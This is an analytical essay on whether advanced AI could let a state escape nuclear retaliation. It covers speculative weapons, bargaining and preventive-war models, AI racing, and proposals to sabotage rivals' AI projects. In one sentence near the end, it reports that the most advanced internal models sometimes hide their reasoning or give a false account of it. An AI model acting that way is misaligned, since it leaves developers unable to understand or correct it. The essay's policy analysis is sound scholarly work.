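The claims about drones concern a known technology, but others concern weapons not yet invented. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a US Senate subcommittee that AGI might suddenly produce a decisive "wonder weapon". His testimony draws on a paper he wrote with his RAND colleague Joel Predd. His example is software so good at finding weaknesses in an enemy's computers that it could prevent the enemy from striking back with cyberattacks. Even if it worked perfectly, such a weapon would not by itself stop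 nuclear retaliation.

Mitre also told the senators that, historically, adopting a new technology well has mattered more than inventing it first. Germany's V-2 rocket, one of the original wonder weapons, supports his point. It was the first long-range ballistic missile, and no defence could stop it in flight. Germany fired about 3,000 from September 1944, but they were inaccurate and expensive, and came too late to prevent its defeat the following May.

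MacAskill and Moorhouse give a more specific list of what a century of progress in a decade might bring, including drones, new pathogens and nuclear arsenals many times larger than today's. They think a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities cools the climate, is unlikely even after a full-scale war with present arsenals but would become much more likely with far larger ones. Building more warheads could therefore make a state's deterrent safer but make a failure of deterrence more disastrous for everyone.

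### Molecular manufacturing as a weapon

Their list also includes atomically precise manufacturing, which the engineer Eric Drexler made famous in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Drexler imagined machines called assemblers that would build objects one molecule at a time. They could also build more assemblers, so production could grow extremely fast. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes his warning that artificial "bacteria" might spread and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", a scenario that became known as grey goo. According to the Foresight Institute's *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators*, he later described the fear as obsolete because a factory could use the technology without any machine that can copy itself in the wild.

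*Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), by the physicist Mark Gubrud, contains one of the earliest uses of the term "artificial general intelligence". It argues that a state with a large enough lead in nanotechnology could probably disarm every rival. Insect-sized devices could enter a rival's territory undetected and disable its weapons. Vast numbers of tiny sensors could find its submarines, and cheap interceptors could stop its remaining missiles. Machines could also dig deep shelters for a whole population, which would reduce the damage from weapons that get through, although the cities above would still burn.

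Gubrud did not expect any state to get such a lead. Being first by a few years would cost far more than being second, so rivals would probably be close behind. A state that was behind could also use ordinary technology to build tens of thousands of nuclear weapons within about a decade. He worried more about an arms race between equals. Both sides would know that if machines doubled their numbers every 15 minutes, a country that started 15 minutes late would have half as many weapons as its rival.

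The value of a head start depends on the doubling time. The table compares Gubrud's figure with two from MacAskill and Moorhouse. They note that fruit flies can double their mass in less than a week, and they estimate that a robot doing manual work could pay for a second robot in under six months.

| Doubling time | Time to grow about a thousandfold | Advantage from starting a month earlier |
|---|---|---|
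| 15 minutes | 2.5 hours | Enormous, until materials run out |
| 1 week | 10 weeks | About 20 times as much |
| 6 months | 5 years | 12% more |

A one-month lead would hardly matter if production depended on robots and ordinary factories. It would be decisive only if machines could copy themselves about as fast as insects breed.

Nobody has built an assembler in the forty years since Drexler's book. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that no mechanical tool could control atoms in the way an assembler would have to. Open Philanthropy points out that existing products such as carbon nanotubes also count as nanotechnology, but they don't allow programmable manufacturing of large objects. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that living cells already contain molecular machines, which proves that some version is possible. However, cells work mostly in water and with a narrow range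 of materials, so they are weak evidence that anyone could mass-produce interceptors this way.

### Can anyone reason about unknown weapons?

Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, compares this kind of debate to Calvinball, a comic-strip game in which the players make up the rules as they go. If someone fears that AI will take over a rival's launch network, one answer is that the rival can disconnect it from all other networks. The first person can then suggest that AI will brainwash or blackmail the people who run it, which leaves no answer.

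Fearon argues that if AI can have any power that physics permits, there are infinitely many threats and no way to protect against them all. The only rational policy would then be to destroy all research on such AI everywhere, by force if necessary. Even racing to build it first would make little sense, because nobody could trust their own government with such powers.

Although Fearon is right that a possibility is not a forecast, governments can compare policies without knowing what the threat will be. For example, a mixed nuclear force is safer against an unknown method of attack than one that relies on submarines alone.

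Another answer is to work out what even a superintelligence could not do, as Edward Geist and Alvin Moon attempted in a 2025 RAND working paper, *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*. Fearon notes that they derive limits from the laws of physics and from computational complexity, the study of how much computing a problem requires. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* adds a limit from chaos. In a chaotic system, small measurement errors grow until they ruin the forecast. If the error doubles every two days, forecasting 20 days further ahead requires measurements about 1,000 times as precise, and forecasting 40 days further ahead requires measurements about a million times as precise.

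These limits help a defender that relies on unpredictability, but they don't rule out many weapons, because engineers rarely need to predict individual events. Physicists in the 1940s could calculate how a large mass of uranium would behave, even though nobody can predict when a particular atom will decay. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* similarly argues that an AI that could do the work of 10 trillion exceptionally able people, each thinking 100 times faster than normal, would not be omniscient.

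### What radar and fission suggest

History also gives reason not to dismiss weapons that nobody can yet describe. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through". Early in 1935 the Air Ministry asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt whether radio waves could work as a death ray. His assistant, Arnold Wilkins, calculated that this would take far too much power but thought that reflected waves could reveal aircraft. Five years later, radar was guiding British fighters against German bombers. Nuclear weapons were developed almost as fast. Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine" in 1933, chemists in Berlin discovered fission in December 1938, and the United States destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb less than seven years later.

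The radar story also shows that physical limits can help identify impossible weapons, since a short calculation was enough to rule out the death ray. No country kept radar or fission to itself for long. Germany developed radar independently, and several governments looked into atomic bombs soon after scientists published the discovery of fission. An AI company or government that made a comparable discovery might not publish it, so its rivals would get less warning.

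The historical record doesn't establish how likely such a discovery is. No state has found a way to escape retaliation from a major nuclear power since about the mid-1960s, but those 60 years are consistent with different rates of discovery. If breakthroughs came once every 1,000 years on average at the normal pace of progress, the chance of seeing none in 60 years would be 94%. If they came once every 200 years, it would still be 74%. A century of progress in a decade would bring about a 10% chance of a breakthrough in the first case and 39% in the second.

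### What factories and tests do to surprise

After a scientific breakthrough, a weapon still has to be built. More than 80% of the money for the wartime American bomb project went on the plants that made uranium and plutonium, and only about 4% on the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed the bombs. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine history running ten times faster, so that only about 200 days separate the discovery of fission from the first nuclear test. For that to happen, the plants would have to be built faster too. If half of a six-year programme is research and only the research becomes ten times faster, the programme still takes 3.3 years. Other countries would have much of that time to notice new factories using satellites and spies, though they might not understand what the factories were for.

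Tests can also reveal a secret weapon, but a government may not need to test. The United States dropped its uranium bomb on Hiroshima without a full-scale test of the design because the scientists were confident it would work. Their predictions were less reliable for hydrogen bombs. A 1954 test was about two and a half times as powerful as predicted because they had overlooked a reaction in the fuel. AI might have caught that mistake, but a leader who intended to rely on an untested weapon against a nuclear power would have to be sure that the AI had not made a different one.

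Software is the most likely source of a sudden wonder weapon because it needs no factory, but its victims can often repair the damage. Equipment that permanently destroys submarines or missiles takes longer to build and is harder to hide. Preparations for Spiderweb went unnoticed for a year and a half partly because small drones and trucks look ordinary, and a larger attack might combine ordinary-looking equipment with much better software. Gubrud's assemblers would weaken the protection that slow construction gives, because a state could keep its designs secret and then build an arsenal in days.

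## How an approaching loss of deterrence changes bargaining

A state that became immune from nuclear retaliation could benefit without attacking anyone. Its rivals would lose their strongest threat against it, so it could press them harder in every dispute. But rivals that saw this coming might go to war, or attack that state's AI projects, while they could still retaliate, so the period before a state gains immunity could be more dangerous than the period after.

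### Bargaining by risk

When two states can destroy each other's cities, neither can believably threaten to start a nuclear war over an ordinary dispute. They use brinkmanship instead, taking steps that raise the risk of war, such as putting their forces on alert. Kroenig's formula for the greatest risk a state can accept is V / (V + C), where V is the value it places on the dispute and C is what it would lose in a nuclear war. A state that values the dispute at 10 and would lose 90 can accept a risk of up to 10%.

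Suppose one of two such states becomes nearly immune to retaliation and would lose only 5. It can accept a risk of up to 67%, while its rival still has to back down if the risk exceeds 10%.

The rival's own threats also lose force. Raising the risk of war to 10% used to impose an expected loss of 9 on its opponent, almost as much as the prize was worth, but now imposes a loss of only 0.5. To outlast the immune state, the rival would have to value the dispute at more than 180, eighteen times as much as its opponent does. The rival might value its own survival that highly, but probably not a distant ally.

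### Why states fight when a deal would be better

War destroys things that both sides want, so both should prefer a deal that reflects how the war would probably end. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100, the first has a 60% chance of winning it, and a war would do damage worth 10 to each. Fighting is worth 50 to the first state and 30 to the second, so both gain from any deal that gives the first between 50 and 70.

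Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why rational governments sometimes miss such deals. States have private information about their strength and resolve, and reason to lie about it. They may also face a commitment problem, in which no deal holds because one side would later gain by breaking it.

A large advantage from striking first creates one kind of commitment problem. Suppose whoever attacks first wins 90% of the time, and each side's losses from war equal 30% of the prize. Each state then needs at least 60% of the prize to prefer peace, and they can't both have that. Two states that could each disarm the other might be in this position. Secure second-strike forces prevent it, because each side would lose more in a war than the prize is worth. Fearon doubts that leaders often reason this way, and thinks fear of a growing rival has mattered more.

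### A worked case of preventive war

Preventive war is war begun now to avoid facing a stronger rival later. The following example uses a version of the model in *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006).

Two nuclear states dispute a good worth 1 a year, such as influence over a region. Each year counts for 0.9 times as much as the year before, so the good is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which totals 10. One state is declining. If it fights now, it expects to get half the good on average, so fighting is worth 5 minus the damage from the war. Next year its rival will be immune to nuclear retaliation, and the declining state would then expect to get only 5% of the good, or 0.5.

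To avoid a war now, the rival can give the declining state at most the whole good this year, which is worth 1. It can also promise a generous share later, but once it is immune it can take 95% by force. If fighting then costs it nothing, it has no reason to accept less, so a promise to leave the declining state more than 5% is not credible. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 1.45, to the declining state. It does better by fighting now if the war costs it less than 3.55.

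Both sides would prefer to share the good equally forever, which would give the declining state 5 without a war. But the rival can't commit to this. Fearon assumes an even harsher peace, in which the growing state makes all the demands and leaves its opponent as little as it can. With these numbers, the declining state could get nothing after the first year, and it would be better off fighting if its losses from war were below 4.

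Fearon stresses that a declining state fights because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. In 1914, German leaders worried about Russia's growing army partly because a stronger Russia could do more in the Balkans to undermine their ally, Austria-Hungary. Fearon thinks that even if Russia had wanted to promise restraint, the promise would have been too plainly unenforceable to be worth making.

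### What changes the result

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Value of fighting now, before costs | Most that peace can be worth | Fighting pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5 | 1.45 | 3.55 |
| The declining state expects only 30% if it fights now | 3 | 1.45 | 1.55 |
| It would still expect 20% after its rival's gains | 5 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
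| A later war would cost the rival 2 | 5 | 3.25 | 1.75 |
| A later war would cost the rival 4 | 5 | 5.05 | Never pays |
| Its expected share falls by 5 points a year, from 50% to 5% | 5 | 5.05 | Never pays |
| Each year counts for half as much as the year before | 1 | 1.05 | Never pays |

A small remaining ability to retaliate makes a large difference to the bargain. If the rival would lose 4 in a later war, perhaps because one submarine might survive, the rival has reason to leave the declining state a much larger share, though perhaps not the full amount in the table.

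The speed of the decline matters just as much. When the declining state loses only 5 points a year, its rival can compensate it for each year's loss by giving it most of the disputed good that year. Powell shows that large, rapid shifts in power also explain the other wars that Fearon attributes to commitment problems.

The growing state can also prevent a war by limiting its own gains. Fearon compares this to the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory let others gain some too. In the original example, the growing state would have to leave the declining state with an expected share of about 44%, or 22% if fighting now would cost the declining state 2. A state with an AI lead could limit its gains by sharing its AI or building fewer interceptors. Giving the other state a copy of an AI model would be a more believable concession than giving it access to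 the leader's computers, because the leader could cut off access once it was immune but could not take back a copy.

### Limited attacks under the threat of nuclear war

An all-out nuclear war would cause losses far greater than 3.55. If such a war is worth minus 100 to the declining state, a loss ten times as large as the value of everything in dispute, that state will never choose it. But it might choose a limited attack, such as sabotaging the rival's AI projects, and accept some risk that the conflict would become nuclear.

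If the attack would preserve the balance, the declining state could still expect half the good, worth 5. With r as the risk of nuclear war, attacking is the better choice when 5(1 − r) − 100r is greater than 1.45, which is true for any risk below about 3.4%.

The limit falls to about 0.35% if nuclear war is valued at minus 1,000. If the attack has only a 50% chance of preserving the balance, the limit is 1.7%. An attack that only delayed immunity would justify much less risk. If it gave the declining state three years of an equal share before its share fell to 5%, it would be worthwhile only at a risk below about 0.3%, unless the state could repeat the attack. The proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction depends on threats of such attacks.

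These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody can measure the harm of a nuclear war and the value of influence over a region on the same scale. But they show how a government could rationally run a small risk of a war it would never deliberately start.

### What the model leaves out

Fearon's model treats each state as a single decision-maker that cares only about the average result. In the model, the winner of a war keeps everything forever, no third country takes part, and the declining state can't rebuild its deterrent. A real state might be able to rebuild its deterrent with decoys, new submarines or its own AI.

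The model also does not predict when a war will start. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Fearon thinks that fear of Russian growth made Germany more willing to risk war in 1914 but did not cause the war by itself.

The growing state's friendliness also makes no difference in the model, because even a well-meaning state would use its new leverage. *Hedging for Better Bets* reaches a more hopeful result by assuming that the declining state does not know whether the two states' interests conflict. If the declining state limits its rival's growth without going to war, a hostile rival has less to gain from pretending to be friendly, so friendly behaviour becomes better evidence of friendly intentions. In that model, a rational state starts a preventive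 war only if it knows that the two sides' goals are incompatible. China and the United States might compete under such a policy for years without fighting, but the policy would be hard to maintain if one of them expected the other to become immune from nuclear retaliation within months.

### When a rival misjudges the lead

So far we have assumed that both states know when immunity will arrive. In practice they might disagree, as Russia and Japan disagreed about their chances of winning before their war in 1904. Russian leaders believed they would almost certainly win, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty. According to Fearon, Japan had better intelligence about both armies, but Russia would not have believed Japan if it had simply announced its chances, and revealing its war plan might have made the plan fail.

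AI could make such disagreements more common. Delaney notes in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that satellites can reveal the size of a data centre but not which algorithms it runs. Spies inside the leading project could supply some of that information. Rendall and colleagues add that a state might enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. It would then stand firm, relying on a deterrent that no longer worked.

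*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) examines what happens when a state's own military investments cause the shift in power. According to Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, most large and rapid shifts happen this way, and few come from economic growth. If the investment is fully visible, the threat of preventive war deters the state from making it, and peace lasts. If the state can hide the investment, it may try to complete the shift before its rival can respond. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence of the investment.

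Other governments could see a missile shield being built, but not an improvement in software for finding submarines. By this reasoning, the shield might provoke a confrontation early, while its owner could still stop building it. Suspicion that a state had the software could provoke an attack at any time, even if that state had never developed it.

To include this doubt in the earlier example, suppose the declining state believes there is a probability q that its rival is about to become immune, and that otherwise the balance will last. The limited attack is then worthwhile at any risk of nuclear war below q × 3.4%. If the state is 50% sure, it will accept a risk of up to 1.7%, and if it is only 10% sure, up to 0.34%. Half the attacks made at 50% certainty would be against a rival that was not about to become immune.

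The political scientist Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that beliefs matter even if Fearon is right that AI cannot disarm a nuclear power. A government that wrongly expected to lose its deterrent would have the same reason to attack as one that was correct. Better information would prevent such mistaken attacks, but it wouldn't always prevent war. A government that learned for certain that its rival was about to become immune to retaliation would accept twice the risk it accepted when it put the chance at 50%.

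### Gradual and abrupt gains

Pruet and colleagues compare two ways in which AI might improve as developers use more computing power. In both, the leading state can race ahead or agree to keep rough parity, while a permanently trailing state can wait or try to cripple the leader's AI. If capabilities rise gradually, the trailing state loses by attacking and can tolerate waiting. If they jump at some threshold and quickly give the leader a decisive advantage, the trailing state has a much stronger reason to attack first.

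The example above gives a similar result, but an abrupt gain in AI need not cause an abrupt loss of deterrence, because building enough interceptors and sensors would probably take years. If the declining state's expected share fell by 15 points a year for three years, from 50% to 5%, the state would gain by fighting at the start only if the damage from fighting were less than 0.85. It would gain from a limited attack only if the risk of nuclear war were below about 0.8%.

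However, deterrence might weaken unevenly. A state that could destroy twenty cities deters its rivals almost as well as one that could destroy two hundred, so most of the change in bargaining power might come at the end of the build-up. In that case, the weaker state could wait until the build-up was nearly complete before attacking.

Pruet and colleagues also describe "spiky AI", which is extraordinarily good at a few tasks, such as cybersecurity, and ordinary at others. AI that progressed slowly overall might still cause a sudden shift if detecting submarines were one of its strengths.

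### The "suicide region"

A race to build AI could also tempt governments to deploy systems they think are dangerous. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two identical states competing to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost I. If the system is safe, which has probability π, that state wins a prize V and the other gets nothing. If the system is unsafe, both states suffer a loss D.

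| Choice | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Deploy first | πV − (1 − π)D − I |
| Let the rival deploy first | −(1 − π)D |

The disaster appears in both rows, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Deploying first is better whenever V exceeds I / π, however large D is. Suppose π is 80%, I is 10 and D is 1,000. Deploying first is then better than letting the rival go first if the prize is worth more than 12.5, but it has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 262.5. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". With a prize of 100, a state expects to lose 130 by deploying first, but it deploys anyway because it expects to lose 200 if its rival goes first.

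Doubling D to 2,000 widens the region, because deployment would then need a prize of 512.5 to be worthwhile, but a prize of 12.5 would still justify racing. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a more destructive war makes a state less willing to strike because it can expect to survive if it refrains.

The result depends on three strong assumptions. The first is that at least one state will deploy now, whatever the other does. Tan compares going first with going second but leaves out the case where both states wait, in which neither would lose anything and both could make their systems safer. He accepts that states may cooperate before a race begins, and cites a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from unsafe AI outweighs the advantage of being first.

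Another assumption is that disaster is equally likely whichever state deploys. If each state thinks its own system is safer, racing becomes more attractive, especially to those that fear disaster most. With D at 1,000, a state that believed its system was 5 percentage points less likely to cause disaster would expect an extra benefit of 50 from going first.

The third assumption is that the winner takes nearly everything. If the loser kept 40% of the prize, the state would need a prize of 62.5 to prefer going first, and if the loser kept half, going first would bring no advantage. A rival with a secure second strike might well keep a large share, because the winner could not safely take it. Tan proposes that states agree in advance to share the prize, but this faces Fearon's commitment problem. A winner powerful enough to take everything could ignore the agreement unless its rivals could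 still enforce it.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma before criticising it. If both states hold back, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, so racing seems best whatever the other does. However, the paper lists preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race. If the risk of attack reduced the payoff for racing alone from 4 to below 3, a state would do better to hold back as long as its rival did.

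### Promises that a rival could believe

Delaney applies both of Fearon's explanations to superintelligence and considers the commitment problem more serious. Other countries normally punish a state that breaks a treaty, for example by reducing trade. But they could not effectively punish a state with a decisive strategic advantage, so its earlier promises would be worth little. He thinks a country that developed superintelligence alone would have a more than 50% chance of gaining such an advantage.

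A reader who had studied the question replied that the chance was below 10%, because defeating a second strike would be very hard. In the earlier example, a government that believed the higher figure would accept about five times as much risk of nuclear war to stop its rival as one that believed the lower one. Another reader expected superintelligence to look mostly like a harmless commercial product, with military uses that developed slowly and out of sight. Governments might then be less alarmed, but they might also fail to notice a real threat until it was too late to bargain.

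One of Delaney's two suggestions for making promises believable is that AI might produce reliable lie detectors, which would show whether leaders intended to keep an agreement. This would reduce uncertainty about motives, but the problem Fearon describes doesn't come from dishonesty. A leader could sincerely promise restraint and then change their mind after gaining power, or lose office to someone who had promised nothing.

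His other idea is to build the AI so that it refuses to help its own country overpower others. That would address the problem more directly, because the restraint would not depend on who was in office. But foreign governments would need to verify the restraint without learning how to build the system, and the owner must not be able to retrain the AI later.

### Would a faster race be safer?

Two writers in the collection by Kreps and colleagues disagree about how quickly AI could change the nuclear balance. Miles Brundage warns that if a state believes a rival will soon neutralise its nuclear deterrent, the pressure to strike first could become overwhelming, even if the state's information is incomplete. The Cold War powers had years to develop ideas about deterrence and build trust between their armed forces, but AI could change the balance in weeks or months.

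Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when governments are unsure what their rivals can do. She argues that faster progress would shorten this period, provided the main governments could observe it. AGI might then help both sides predict how a crisis would develop. She forecasts that AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which makes a long period of uncertainty seem more likely. Brundage, by contrast, expects AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027.

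They address different causes of war. If mistakes are the main danger, Kreps has a good argument. Suppose each year of uncertainty carries a 1% risk of war by miscalculation. The total risk would be 9.6% over ten years but only 2% over two. Shortening the race from ten years to two would then be safer as long as it added less than about 7.6 percentage points to the risk of deliberate attack. But if AI can actually remove a rival's deterrent, faster progress makes the commitment problem worse, and perfect information doesn't solve it. Kreps's condition that governments can observe one another's progress is also hard to meet in a race, because each side wants to protect its lead.

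In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues gave reasons to doubt that a preventive war is likely. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Attacks might not destroy a rival's AI programme, and it is hard to imagine a government fighting a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a government might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very fast. An AI race could also make existing disputes more dangerous, particularly the one over Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips.

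They conclude that the United States should avoid provoking a race, and that China does not yet appear to be trying to win one. If they are right about China, American leaders who describe AI as a contest for dominance may create the danger they want to avoid. President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Chinese planners could worry that the American government believes this even if they don't believe it themselves.

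### What an immune state could demand

A state immune from nuclear retaliation could most easily do the things its rival used to deter. An immune United States could send troops to defend Ukraine with much less fear of Russian nuclear weapons, and an immune China could attack Taiwan with much less fear of American ones. The result would depend more on conventional forces. The United States would gain more against Russia, whose conventional forces are much weaker, than against China near the Chinese coast.

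Making a rival give something up would be harder, as the few concessions the United States won during its nuclear monopoly suggest. The immune state would still have to make its threats believable. Suppose it wants a concession worth 2 units and expects to lose 1 unit in a war, through casualties and lost trade. Its threat to fight is believable. Without immunity, it might lose 100 units in a nuclear war, and it could not have accepted more than about a 2% risk of that for the same concession. But if the concession is worth only 0.5 units, even an immune state would rather do without it than fight.

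A demand creates another commitment problem if meeting it would further weaken the rival. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands that Stalin wanted for the defence of Leningrad. Fearon writes that the Finns feared Stalin would use the gains to demand more, and the refusal led to war. A demand that a nuclear state give up its remaining weapons or its AI programme would raise the same fear on a much larger scale. The rival might accept a smaller loss, such as conceding a border dispute, and still resist disarmament almost regardless of the consequences.

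Temporary immunity could give a state a reason to start a preventive war. Suppose the immune state expects to get 95% of the good, worth 9.5, if it fights now, but its rival will restore the old balance next year. Peace would give the immune state at most 1 this year and 0.9 × 5 from later years, or 5.5 in total, so it gains by fighting if its losses from the war are less than 4. It would be in the same position as the United States before 1949, except that its main rival might already have nuclear weapons it would need to destroy. It could also demand inspections or limits that would stop the rival from recovering, but the rival would have a strong reason to delay until the immunity ended.

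### Would allies join or fear it?

Allies would find a promise of defense much more believable if it came from a protector immune from nuclear retaliation, because that protector would lose little in a nuclear war and could run a much larger risk for them. During the Cold War, European governments doubted that an American president would risk New York to save Paris, and France built its own nuclear weapons partly for that reason.

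Defences against nuclear attack that covered the United States would not necessarily cover allies such as Poland or Japan. A rival that could no longer hit American cities might threaten Polish or Japanese cities instead, so allies would probably ask for a share in the defences before they supported a confrontation.

Allies would also have less power to refuse the protector's own demands. A state that had learned to find Russian submarines could probably find British and French ones, so Britain and France would keep their deterrents only as long as it allowed them to. Delaney's argument applies to allies too, because they could not punish a dominant state for breaking its promises.

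Western European states signed the North Atlantic Treaty in April 1949, while the United States still had a nuclear monopoly. They feared the nearby Soviet army more than the power of a distant ally. States next to Russia or China might likewise side with the leading state. A country with no dangerous neighbour would have less reason to do so, and one already in dispute with the leading state might help its rival restore the balance.

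## Sabotage, arms build-ups and treaties

A state that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent can sabotage its rival's AI projects, strengthen its own forces or try to negotiate limits. Sabotage could work fastest, but it could also start the war the state wants to avoid.

### The proposal for mutual sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in March 2025. They expect that any major power would threaten to disable a rival's AI project before the rival developed a superintelligence that could dominate it. If every government expected this response, none would gain by racing for dominance.

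The state begins by spying on its rival's AI companies. If a project looks dangerous, the state warns its rival to stop. If the rival continues, the state can secretly interfere with the training of the rival's models, then openly launch cyberattacks on its data centres. It can then attack the data centres physically, and the last step is wider hostilities. The rival has a chance to back down at each stage.

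Several measures are supposed to keep deterrence by sabotage stable. Governments would tell one another which projects they would attack and how they would escalate. Companies would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people. States would also avoid protecting their projects too well, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty kept both superpowers exposed to attack. Later, AI systems could inspect a rival's data centres and report only whether they had found a violation, without revealing commercial secrets.

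RAND's Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence kept the peace because neither side could strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM needs both sides to be constantly ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that MAIM works by prevention and compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, though Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

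### Would China attack, and would the United States back down?

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published an attempt to put numbers on the argument. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, assumes that the United States is ahead and divides the argument into three claims:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70% likely).
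- If so, China delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attacks (60%).
- If so, the United States backs down to avoid a world war (60%).

Together, these figures give about a 25% chance that the process works as described. The chance would be 39% if each figure were ten percentage points higher, and 15% if each were ten points lower.

The first claim concerns what China's leaders believe, so it could be true even if no lead in AI can defeat nuclear deterrence. Delaney notes that many influential people in China doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence. China might also prefer to copy or steal American models. This would be safer than attacking data centres, and China could not continue doing it if it destroyed the projects it was learning from.

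RAND analysts raised another problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that stops its AI project in response to a threat loses about as much as it would if the threat were carried out, so it may as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails. Suppose that the state gets half of a disputed good, worth 5, if its project ends, whether by choice or through sabotage, and 9.5 if it wins the race. If sabotage has a 90% chance of working, racing has an expected gain of 0.45 over stopping. To deter the state, successful sabotage would have to do additional harm worth more than 0.5, or more than 4.5 if it worked only half the time.

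Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even if the rival kept going, because the rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal hostile intentions. The first point is reasonable, but the second is weaker because a peaceful state that feared an attack would also protect its data centres.

### When should a state act?

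In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence effective. They think AI lacks four of them and may lack the other three. One missing feature is a clear threshold. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves through many small steps, none of which seems worth a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest a threshold, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that favours an international halt to AI development, criticises the proposal. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, it suggests that a recursion could take only days or weeks.

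Even a slow recursion would be hard to pinpoint. AI completes a growing share of OpenAI's research tasks without help, but people still direct the work, and no particular share would mark when they stopped mattering.

The paper also argues that a threshold need not be exact. The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the grid. However, an AI company can't stay clear of a vague limit on AI research as easily as a state can avoid attacking a power grid, because the same research improves the company's commercial products.

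### What outsiders can see of an AI project

A rival that judged American AI by the products on sale would underestimate it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in November, reports that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. People at the companies are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, which would make the gap harder to see. Even the developers may misjudge these models, because the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or give a false account of it, according to Mills's sources.

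The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, assumed that breakthroughs would stay fairly visible because companies profit from publicity. The Axios report weakens that assumption but doesn't refute it. Anthropic revealed something about its unreleased model by using it to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. More than two dozen people also talked to a reporter, so a foreign intelligence service could probably learn at least as much. But a government could know that a stronger model exists without knowing whether the model could help find that government's submarines.

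False alarms would be common even with good spies. Suppose that one of twenty large AI projects threatens the nuclear balance, and that spies flag a dangerous project 90% of the time and a harmless one 10% of the time. On average, they would flag 0.9 dangerous projects and 1.9 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of their warnings would be wrong.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, and that governments without agreed rules might attack even sooner. This is a good argument for communication and inspections but a weaker one for preparing attacks, because a government with an attack ready has less reason to wait for better information.

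### How much time could sabotage buy?

Even a temporary delay can matter. Pimpale estimated the American lead at about seven months, so a six-month delay to American work would nearly eliminate it if China kept working at full speed. Six months would also give China time to build decoy launchers and cover roads with netting, but not to replace its submarines.

Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage is feasible because advanced AI depends on fragile chip supply chains and on huge data centres, which give off too much heat to hide easily underground. Mazarr replies that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Both could be right, since damaging a few sites might delay one project without stopping a whole country's AI industry.

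Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. The proposal therefore discourages too much protection. But companies also need security against criminals and terrorists, who might exploit a weakness left open for a foreign government.

### Escalation between nuclear powers

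Delaney lists possible attacks ranging from hacking to nuclear explosions high above the United States that would destroy electronics across the country. He thinks the most extreme attacks are much less likely. But even a cyberattack carries some nuclear risk. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

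Attackers could reduce this risk by acting secretly. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that threats of retaliation do little to deter an attacker that expects to remain anonymous, but that attacks small enough to hide may also achieve less. A state that wanted to stop a large, well-protected project might therefore have to accept being identified as the attacker.

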